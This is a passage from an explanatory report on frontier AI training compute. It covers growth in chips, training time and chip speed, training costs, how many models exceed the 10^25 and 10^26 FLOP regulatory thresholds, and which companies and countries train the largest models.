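| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x–1.91x | 0.52 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x | 0.43 | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x–1.48x | 0.34 | 27% |
| The three multiplied | 3.65x | | 1.29 | |
| Compute, measured directly | 4.17x | 3.74x–4.62x | 1.43 | |

The product falls short of the direct figure because some models lack data for one or two of the three factors, so each line describes a somewhat different set of models. Over seven years, the difference would compound to a factor of 2.5. When Epoch AI multiplied the three factors for each model that had all of them and fitted a line to the results, growth came out at 4.27x a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17x.

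Each source's share of the growth is less certain than the total. If the analysis covers the top five models instead of the top ten, extra chips account for 48% of the growth. If it starts in 2017, speed per chip grows 1.6x a year instead of 1.4x.

The table omits utilization because only 22 of the models have an estimate. Among these, utilization rose about 1.1x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0x to 1.2x, which would account for about 7% of the growth. It can't contribute for long, since a developer starting at 40% would reach 100% in under ten years at that rate.

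### Three training runs

Individual runs can differ quite a bit from the trend. The table compares GPT-3 with GPT-4, released almost three years later, and also includes Llama 3.1 405B.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | about 10,000 V100s | about 25,000 A100s | 16,384 H100s |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.25 × 10^14 | 3.1 × 10^14 | 9.9 × 10^14 |
| Utilization | 20% | 34% | 40% |
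| Training time | 14 days | 95 days | 67 days |
| Compute (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

GPT-4's figures come from the leak, and the 67 days for Llama is calculated from the cluster's speed. The number of chips for GPT-3 is calculated from Epoch AI's training time of two weeks, which would require about 10,000 V100s at 20% utilization or about 7,000 at 30%.

From GPT-3 to GPT-4, training time grew almost sevenfold and accounted for nearly half of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew about 2.5-fold. Meta later reached 1.7 times GPT-4's compute with a third fewer chips and less training time, because its H100s were about three times as fast as OpenAI's A100s. Clusters have since grown so much that xAI's Colossus could repeat GPT-3's two-week run in under two hours, according to Epoch AI.

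### Shorter numbers

Part of the gain in speed comes from less precise arithmetic. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, and a 16-bit number holds at most about three. Neural networks tolerate the extra rounding well if developers keep a few sensitive steps, such as long sums, in a longer format. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so the same chip can process more of them each second. Epoch AI notes that halving the number of bits usually doubles the peak speed.

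The usual convention counts a 16-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, so a developer who switches from 32-bit to 16-bit gets more FLOP from the same chips in the same time.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) lists the speeds and early prices of several Nvidia chips. The table adds the H100, with a price from Epoch AI.

| Chip | Release | Format | Peak FLOP/s | Price | FLOP/s per dollar |
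|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | 32-bit | 8 × 10^12 | $5,000 | 1.6 × 10^9 |
| P100 | 2016 | 16-bit | 1.9 × 10^13 | $5,699 | 3.3 × 10^9 |
| V100 (32 GB) | 2018 | 16-bit | 1.25 × 10^14 | $11,458 | 1.1 × 10^10 |
| A100 | 2020 | 16-bit | 3.12 × 10^14 | $15,000 | 2.1 × 10^10 |
| H100 | 2022 | 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | $25,000 | 4.0 × 10^10 |

The P100 is 2.4 times as fast as the K80, but about a factor of two comes from the shorter number format. The much larger jump to the V100 came mostly from tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Between the K80 and the H100, speed rose 124-fold while the price rose fivefold, so a dollar bought about 25 times as much speed, an improvement of 1.5x a year.

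Each switch to a smaller number format gives a one-time increase in speed. Going from 16 bits to 4 would halve the number of bits twice and raise peak speed at most fourfold, about as much as frontier training compute grows in a year. A single halving, averaged over seven years, contributes growth of about 1.1x a year.

### What the growth costs

Developers pay for chip-hours, which have grown by 1.69 × 1.53, or about 2.6x a year. Estimates of spending have grown at nearly the same rate. Cottier and colleagues studied 45 frontier models up to the end of 2023 and found that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. (A later version of the paper gives a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x.)

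Cottier and colleagues count only the value that hardware loses during a training run as that run's hardware cost. GPT-4's hardware would have cost about $800 million to buy, but OpenAI could keep using it after the run. They assume that hardware loses value by a factor of 1.38 each year, in line with the improvement of newer chips. If OpenAI began training two years after the A100 came out, the hardware was worth about $420 million at the start. Over 95 days, it would have lost about $35 million in value, at a rate of 0.32 a year (the natural logarithm of 1.38). Electricity brings the total close to the published estimate of $40 million.

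On average, chips make up 44% of the cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. Using cloud rental prices instead doubles the estimated costs but gives a similar growth rate, 2.6x a year. Leaving out Google's TPUs, which have no market price because Google doesn't sell them, raises the rate to 2.9x.

Cottier and colleagues think their cost estimates for individual models are accurate only to within a factor of three to four for models trained on GPUs and a factor of five for those trained on TPUs. Some entries in Epoch AI's current cost table also look odd. AlphaGo Zero cost six times as much as the image classifier ResNeXt-101 but supposedly took a thirteenth of the compute. This supports the suspicion that the newer compute figure for AlphaGo Zero leaves out the self-play games, since the cost probably includes the chips that ran them.

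Spending and compute are related by a simple product:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

In Epoch AI's table, training GPT-3 cost $2 million and training Grok 4 cost $500 million. Over the five years between them, training compute grew about 1,600-fold, with spending up 250-fold and compute per dollar up about 6.5-fold. Spending grew 3.0x per year and compute per dollar 1.4x, which multiply to 4.2x per year for compute.

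The 2.4x estimate is harder to reconcile with 4.2x growth in compute, because compute per dollar would have to improve 1.75x a year. The 1.38x rate that Cottier and colleagues use applies to 32-bit arithmetic, so the move to shorter number formats and tensor cores probably explains much of the difference. Better utilization would explain some of the rest.

More recently, Epoch AI estimated that training costs grow 3.5x a year. It also estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49x a year since 2023, though most of that improvement came after mid-2024, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100 generation. Multiplying the two rates gives 5.2x, close to the 5x annual growth in training compute for frontier language models. The 3.5x estimate therefore fits recent growth better than the earlier 2.4x, although the two rates multiplied here may cover different periods.

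Cottier and colleagues expected the largest training run to cost over $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing 2.4x a year. At either growth rate, the cost would rise from Grok 4's $500 million in July 2025 to $1 billion during the first half of 2026.

### Why runs can't keep getting longer

Training time has the clearest limit of these factors, because a developer who starts a very long run commits to the methods, and often the chips, available at the time. A rival who waits can start with better ones and overtake the first developer.

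Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a formula. Suppose that a developer has a fixed budget and wants to have done as much training as possible by a deadline T. Starting at time S, the developer buys chips whose performance per dollar is H(S), which grows at a continuous rate g. The compute per dollar by the deadline is

H(S) × (T − S)

Waiting raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives g × (T − S) = 1, so the best run length is 1/g.

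With g = 0.281 for chips alone, the best length for a training run is about 3.6 years. Better algorithms get the same result from less compute, so counting them shortens it to 1.2 years. If budgets also grow, it falls to 6.5 months without the ability to add chips during the run, or 10.2 months with it.

Epoch AI later updated the inputs to improvements of 1.35x a year for chips and 3x for algorithms:

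12 / (ln 1.35 + ln 3) ≈ 8.6 months

If a deadline is 18 months away, a training run that starts immediately does 18 months of work at today's efficiency. A run that starts 9.4 months later has chips and methods that are together three times as efficient, so in 8.6 months it does what would take about 26 months at today's efficiency. Even a run that covers only the last three months does the equivalent of about 17 months of work, nearly as much as the run that took the whole period.

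Developers don't seem to plan this way, though. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, written after a 2023 mentorship program with Epoch AI, tested the theory on 95 past runs. On average, these runs used chips that were two and a half years old, and longer runs didn't use worse chips. New chips also come out only every year or two, so a short delay often gains nothing. A company can use its chips for something else after a run, which makes a short run on many chips cheaper than the formula assumes.

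These objections are good, but most don't support very long runs. Cheap reuse of chips favours shorter runs, and the longest run in the data lasted only six months. An Epoch AI researcher replied to the critique in a comment, saying that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expected a ceiling of about a year. It seems reasonable to use the formula as a rough upper limit, not as a description of how companies choose how long to train.

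Since 2020, the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, it would reach the limit around May 2027 (interval: August 2025 to September 2029). If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would drop from 4.17x a year to about 2.7x (4.17 ÷ 1.53), and for language models from 5x to about 3.6x (5 ÷ 1.4).

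Bigger clusters could make up some of the difference. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. Developers can also spread a training run across several sites.

### Frontier runs and the world's chips

Training compute has grown by 4–5x a year, but part of that growth comes from longer training runs, which need no extra chips. A comparison with the growth of the world's chip supply should therefore use only the number of chips and their speed, which together have grown by 1.69 × 1.41, or about 2.4x a year.

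| Computing power (FLOP/s) | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Used in frontier training runs | since 2018 | 2.4x |
| Leading AI supercomputers | since 2019 | 2.5x |
| All Nvidia AI chips | since 2019 | 2.3x |
| AI chips from all major designers | since 2022 | 3.3x |
| New AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5x |

Frontier training runs have grown at about the same pace as the supply of Nvidia chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that company-owned systems have grown 2.7x a year, a little faster than the average for leading supercomputers, while public ones have grown more slowly, at 1.9x. The rates for supercomputers, Nvidia's chips, chips from all designers and quarterly sales come from Epoch AI.

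The world's supply of AI computing power grew unusually fast for a while, as quarterly chip sales rose roughly sixfold in 2023, but growth has since slowed. Li puts the latest yearly growth of total capacity at 2.6x, measured in 8-bit operations, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown in sales, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

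When the supply of chips grows faster than the clusters used for frontier runs, each run takes a smaller share of the world's chips, leaving more for experiments and serving users. When the clusters grow faster, their share rises, which can't continue indefinitely. So far the share is small. The largest data center in February 2025 had the capacity of 200,000 H100s, about 3% of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2024. In November 2026 the largest had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, which is again about 3% of the total if total capacity has kept growing 2.6x a year.

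The largest training run could therefore grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips for some years. If training time stopped growing and developers made up for it entirely with more computing power, that power would grow 5x a year. Starting from 3% of the world's supply, the largest run would then need all of it after about five years.

Companies would run into the limit sooner, because final training runs take only a minority of their research compute and they need chips to serve users as well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing power has grown about 4x a year, against about 3x for the world in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had a fifth of the world's supply and grew at those rates, their share after t years would be

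20% × (4/3)^t

It would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% in five. After that, the two companies could grow only as fast as the supply. The price of an hour on a GPU had already risen about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes largely to the two companies' demand.

Faster chip production could postpone the slowdown, but it would be extremely expensive. Investment in AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading companies depend on growth in the total chip supply, this investment would have to more than double every year to keep training compute growing 4x a year, even as chips deliver more computing power per dollar. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically.

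## How many models exceed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

By mid-2025, developers had probably trained at least 33 AI models with more than 10^25 FLOP, and at least two of those with more than 10^26. The numbers for late 2026 must be higher, but there is too little public evidence to say by how much. Researchers count models above these thresholds because lawmakers use the thresholds to decide which models need extra oversight.

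### The laws behind the two lines

The 10^25 FLOP threshold comes from the European Union's AI Act, which has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model falls under these rules if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it does once its training compute exceeds the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

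Developers of such models must address risks like cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

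The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from US President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report on models whose training exceeded it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Biden's export rules of January 2025 used the same threshold, but the Trump administration dropped them that May.

State laws still use the 10^26 threshold. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. By August 2026 the law was in effect and required developers to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model by the time they deployed it, according to the National Law Review. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier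 AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California may go further. In November 2026 its government recommended mandatory independent testing, a power to order emergency shutdowns, and limits on AI that designs its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The main proposals don't concern the compute threshold.

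### The count so far

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model above 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which uses Epoch AI's data, reports four such models by the end of 2023. Epoch AI counted 24 by the end of 2024, about 30 in April 2025 and 33 by mid-2025.

To find the 33 models, Epoch AI reviewed every recent release from seven companies with enough chips for a training run of that size, including Google, OpenAI and ByteDance. It also checked the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and looked for high scores on common benchmarks and leaderboards. A model became a candidate if it scored at least as well as the weakest of three models known to exceed 10^25 FLOP: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. For Chinese leaderboards, Epoch AI used a lower threshold, based on models known to be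 just under 10^25 FLOP. It then estimated each candidate's compute.

Epoch AI thought another 22 models, such as the Chinese video generators Kling and Seedance, were probably below the threshold but couldn't rule out that they were above it. If all of them were above it, the count would have been 55. The count could also have been lower than 33, because nine of the 25 models with a compute figure were at less than twice the threshold, which is within the usual error for many of these estimates.

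The count also depends on what qualifies as a separate model. Epoch AI doesn't count fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B, but it lists OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 separately. Epoch AI's forecast uses a stricter rule and counts only new pretraining runs, so if OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, all three would count as one model. The list also includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training at the time.

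xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP, at 4.6 × 10^26. Claude Opus 4 followed in May, though its estimate is speculative, and Grok 4 followed in July. GPT-4.5, also released in February, probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP too, although its figure on the list is lower.

Epoch AI's page still showed the mid-2025 list in late November 2026. A new count would be hard to make because almost none of the past year's leading models have even a rough compute estimate, according to *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026). Ritchie points out that the companies know the figures, which they need for regulatory reporting, and could publish them immediately.

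One exception is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 operations, nine or ten times the 10^26 threshold. At least four models therefore exceed 10^26 FLOP, or five if GPT-4.5 is included. The true number is almost certainly larger, because this count omits nearly everything that OpenAI's main rivals released in 2026.

Some open models are now close to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. By the 6ND rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is only 3% below it, and its total compute, including post-training, could easily be above it.

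### Why the count speeds up

When the largest model first passes a fixed compute threshold, it is the only one above it. If the largest model's training compute then grows fivefold a year, a new model can reach the threshold with one-fifth of the largest model's compute after one year, 1/25 after two years, and 1/125 after three.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the total builds up. Between 2020 and 2023, developers released 7 to 19 notable models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, by Kumar and Manning's count. Suppose they release 15 a year in that range, another 15 in the next power of ten down, and so on. Growth of fivefold a year is 0.7 powers of ten, so t years after the frontier passes the line, new models above it appear at a rate of 15 × 0.7 × t a year. Adding these up gives the total:

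N ≈ ½ × 15 × 0.7 × t² ≈ 5.25 × t²

The formula gives about 5 models after one year, 21 after two, 47 after three and 84 after four. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, it gives about 23 models in April 2025, somewhat fewer than the 30 Epoch AI had found.

The total number of models above the threshold grows with the square of the time, so each year adds more models than the last, but the annual percentage increase gets smaller. A regulator that can handle the models from the first two years will have about four times as many to handle after four years.

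### Two forecasts

Kumar and Manning began by estimating the growth of all the computing power used for AI. One source suggested that it would grow 3.4x a year, while the training compute in Epoch AI's data had grown 6.3x a year. They averaged the two rates, giving the first three times as much weight, and got 4.1x a year. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

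Next, they divided each year's training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and about 9% went to models 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest. A tenth of the compute, spent on models a tenth of the size, trains about the same number of models, so the rough calculation above can use the same number for every power of ten. They then drew models at random in each size range until they had used up its compute, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

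Epoch AI instead started from the largest training run. It projected that the compute used in this run would grow 4.6x a year, based on projections of the biggest cluster's cost, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It also assumed that the number of notable models released each year would keep rising by 18% a year, and the number within a factor of ten of the largest by 11%. It then drew models from the historical distribution of sizes.

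The two forecasts came out within about five weeks of each other, in April and May 2025. The table gives the total number of models above each threshold. The ranges for Kumar and Manning are 90% intervals, while those for Epoch AI run from a conservative scenario to an aggressive one.

| End of year | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
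| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 30 (10–80) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | – | 235 (61–528) |

Epoch AI's scenarios differ mainly in how much developers spend and how many models come close to the largest in training compute. In the conservative scenario, spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, and only three models a year come close to the largest. In the aggressive scenario, the largest cluster costs about $1 trillion by 2030, and more than 50 models come close. Epoch AI lowered its spending assumptions for the median and aggressive scenarios after finding that the first versions required an implausible amount of electricity.

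Early evidence on models above 10^25 FLOP fits the projections, since the 33 found by mid-2025 already exceeded the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of that year. The number of models known to exceed 10^26 FLOP falls short. The three or four known by the end of 2025 are at the low end of Kumar and Manning's range and less than half of Epoch AI's median, and the four or five known in late 2026 are below even the conservative scenario.

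Missing compute estimates could explain the whole shortfall. Even on the mid-2025 list, some of the eight models without a compute figure may have passed 10^26 FLOP. The forecasts of how many models would pass 10^26 may also have been too high, but the public data aren't complete enough to show whether they were.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% range. But the test was easy because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. Some of the ranges were also wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2023, the range was 36 to 128 and the actual count was 54.

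Neither forecast gives the number of models that a law will cover. Kumar and Manning note that the EU's rules don't apply to models available only outside the EU, and may not apply to image and video generators. But a company that modifies someone else's model could have duties of its own. The AI Act may also cover models that a developer never releases, as Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, and both forecasts leave those out.

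### Raising, replacing or keeping the line

France and Germany want the EU to raise its threshold for "systemic" AI models to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Several experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also support revising the threshold and letting developers contest the presumption of systemic risk.

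The practical argument for a higher threshold is that regulators have limited staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2026 is right, that is about two models above the current threshold per employee. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) defends thresholds for keeping rules narrow and proportionate, but warns that fixed numbers are particularly likely to become obsolete.

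Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would delay growth in the number of models above it by only about two years. Kumar and Manning forecast that 77 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 and that 81 will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028.

A threshold that rises with the compute of the largest models would avoid this. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could, for example, cover every model trained in the next three months that uses at least a tenth as much compute as the largest existing model. They expect such a rule to capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35.

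If the threshold depends on the largest model, one company's training run would change other companies' obligations. Before Grok-3, the largest model on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which would have put the threshold at 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25, and a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4o would no longer have met it. Developers also keep the training compute of their largest models secret. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence, but smaller companies then couldn't verify the threshold.

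SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. The first two considerations favour a fixed threshold. The law firm Orrick, in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), describes the yearly review as a response to the risk that a fixed threshold will gradually cover more developers than intended. The law's revenue test already exempts small companies from the heaviest duties, however many models they train.

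The best argument for keeping the threshold at 10^25 FLOP is that training methods are improving. Epoch AI cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. At those rates, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 would match one trained with between 9 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^27 FLOP in March 2023. Even the low end of that range is over four times GPT-4's compute. A higher threshold would therefore exempt models more capable than GPT-4, the first model to cross 10^25 FLOP.

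Whether that is acceptable depends on the source of the danger. If the danger comes from what a model can do, the threshold should stay fixed or even fall as methods improve. If it comes mainly from new abilities that nobody has yet learned to handle, the largest models matter most, and the threshold should rise as they grow. The European Commission's research centre has also proposed a measure unrelated to compute, the number of people who use a model, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*.

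The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the whole law, and in July 2025 it was preparing to brief member states on an update. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to one, although tens more models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but the notable changes listed in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* are later deadlines for high-risk systems, two new prohibitions and stronger enforcement powers, not a new compute threshold. The Commission therefore appears to have begun enforcement with the threshold still at 10^25.

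## Which companies and countries train the largest models

By mid-2025, twelve organizations had probably trained an AI model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and seven of them were American. All developers with a known training run above 10^26 FLOP are American.

### Who has held the record

Universities trained the largest models of 2010 and 2011. Google took the record in July 2012, and companies have held it almost continuously since. The table lists the main record holders. All the figures except the last come from Epoch AI.

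| Date | Developer | Model | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | Google | Feature-learning system | 6.0 × 10^17 |
| December 2014 | Google | SNM-skip | 3.0 × 10^20 |
| October 2015 | Google DeepMind | AlphaGo | 3.8 × 10^20 |
| September 2016 | Google | GNMT | 6.6 × 10^21 |
| May 2018 | Facebook (now Meta) | ResNeXt-101 | 8.7 × 10^21 |
| October 2019 | Google DeepMind | AlphaStar | 1.1 × 10^23 |
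| May 2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| October 2021 | Microsoft and Nvidia | Megatron-Turing NLG | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| April 2022 | Google | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| December 2023 | Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| February 2025 | xAI | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| July 2025 | xAI | Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10^27 |

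The University of Oxford may have held the record for training compute for a few months in 2014. OpenAI estimates that training Oxford's image classifier VGG took 8.5 × 10^18 FLOP, about 14 times as much as Google's 2012 system. SNM-skip then took 35 times as much as VGG.

The New York Times figure for GPT-6 Astra, which Parekh cites, fits what OpenAI has said about the hardware. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the training run the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs. The GPUs were Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, 100,000 of them would perform 10^27 operations in about 116 days.

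Larger runs may already exist. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, said in a May 2026 filing that it was training Grok 5, but the passage quoted by Willison (2026) doesn't give the size of the run.

### Growth within companies

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI also fitted trend lines to the largest models of three companies, using only those in each company's top ten.

| Company | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
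|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5x | 3x–10x |
| Google DeepMind | July 2012 to May 2024 | 5x | 4x–6x |
| Meta | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7x | 5x–10x |

The intervals are too wide to show that Meta grew faster than the others. Growth of 5x to 6x a year fits all three companies, so they may well have grown at the same rate. The intervals are also too wide for forecasting a single company's next few models. Over five years, growth of 3x a year multiplies compute by 243, while growth of 10x a year multiplies it by 100,000.

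Even Google DeepMind's fairly narrow interval assumes a steady trend. Lines with a break in January 2018 scored much better on the Bayesian information criterion, but they were slightly worse at predicting models left out of the fit, so Epoch AI kept the straight line. With a break, the growth rate since 2018 would be 3.5x or 5.2x a year, depending on whether the two segments have to meet at the break.

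In the later period, from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, the compute used for OpenAI's largest known model grew about 3.6x a year, which is toward the lower end of the company's interval.

xAI's growth came in one jump. Its training compute rose 15-fold in the six months from Grok-2 to Grok-3, then by only about a tenth in the five months to Grok 4. The jump followed the opening of xAI's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, which had the capacity of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 200,000 by February 2025, according to Epoch AI. Two or three models from a company founded in 2023 can't establish a growth rate, and the estimate for Grok 4 relies on public statements that Epoch AI calls "often vague".

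The mid-2025 list gives 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) and 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), which implies growth of about 6x a year. But given Epoch AI's range for Opus 4, growth could be anywhere from 2.5x to 8x a year, even if the Claude 3 Opus figure is exactly right. Spending is better documented. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at 4x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI.

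### The United States, China and other countries

The twelve organizations that have trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP come from four countries. The table groups the models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list by the developer's home country.

| Country | Developers | Models | Largest listed figure (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7: Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 26 | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 |
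| China | 3: ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu AI | 4 | GLM-4-Plus, 3.6 × 10^25 |
| France | 1: Mistral | 2 | Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1: Aramco | 1 | Metabrain, 1.1 × 10^25 |

The number of developers has probably grown since then. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is just below the threshold. Moonshot AI would be on the list if it trained Kimi K3 on as much data as DeepSeek used for that model.

China's share of large models shrinks as the training compute threshold rises. Chinese developers made about a quarter of the models above 10^23 FLOP in an earlier count by Epoch AI. They made only four of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and have no known model above 10^26.

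The compute gap between Chinese developers and the rest of the world widened after 2021. Using data up to January 2025, Epoch AI found that compute for the largest Chinese language models had grown 2.9x a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8x elsewhere. At 2.9x a year, Chinese developers would have needed about two years to match the compute already used elsewhere, which implies a gap of about 8-fold (2.9²). A different trend line gives growth of 3.5x a year for China and 4.3x elsewhere, and a delay of a year and a half. Comparing only the single largest models gives 3.1x and 4.2x. China's growth is slower in all three estimates, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

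If growth had continued at 2.9x and 4.8x, the gap would be about 22-fold in December 2026. Published figures suggest a larger gap, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro using about a hundredth as much compute as GPT-6 Astra, and Kimi K3 perhaps a fiftieth. Both of these Chinese models are open, however, and Chinese companies may have trained larger ones without publishing the details.

Europe and the Gulf states are further behind. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch AI's data up to August 2026. Apart from Mistral's models, the Swiss model Apertus had one of Europe's largest known training runs, at 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. In the Gulf, Abu Dhabi's Falcon-180B took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, roughly a third as much as Aramco's model.

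### Export controls and Chinese chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The trend line for Chinese models shows growth slowing in October 2021, a year before the controls began. But the date of such a change is never very certain, and companies could train on chips they had stockpiled, so the growth rates are weak evidence of whether the controls had an effect.

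Chip supply is better evidence that Chinese developers are short of compute. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report that Google alone probably has four times as many AI chips as all Chinese companies together.

Domestic chips can't fill the gap soon, partly because Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte is set to grow from almost 3-fold to 9-fold over the same period. Multiplying the two ratios puts Nvidia's total output of computing power at around 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and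 about 100 times in 2028.

Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI describes the tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

Still, domestic chips are good enough for large training runs. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, one of the four Chinese models above 10^25 FLOP, on its own Ascend chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim.

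Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capacity of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, up from 19,000 in June 2025. That is about 7% of the capacity at the time of Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Memphis. If the whole site trained one model at 40% utilization, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in under four days but would need about a year to match the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra.

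Looser export controls could change this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that wants to keep the controls, calculates that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so three million of them would also provide more computing power than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

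### How much computing power the leading developers use

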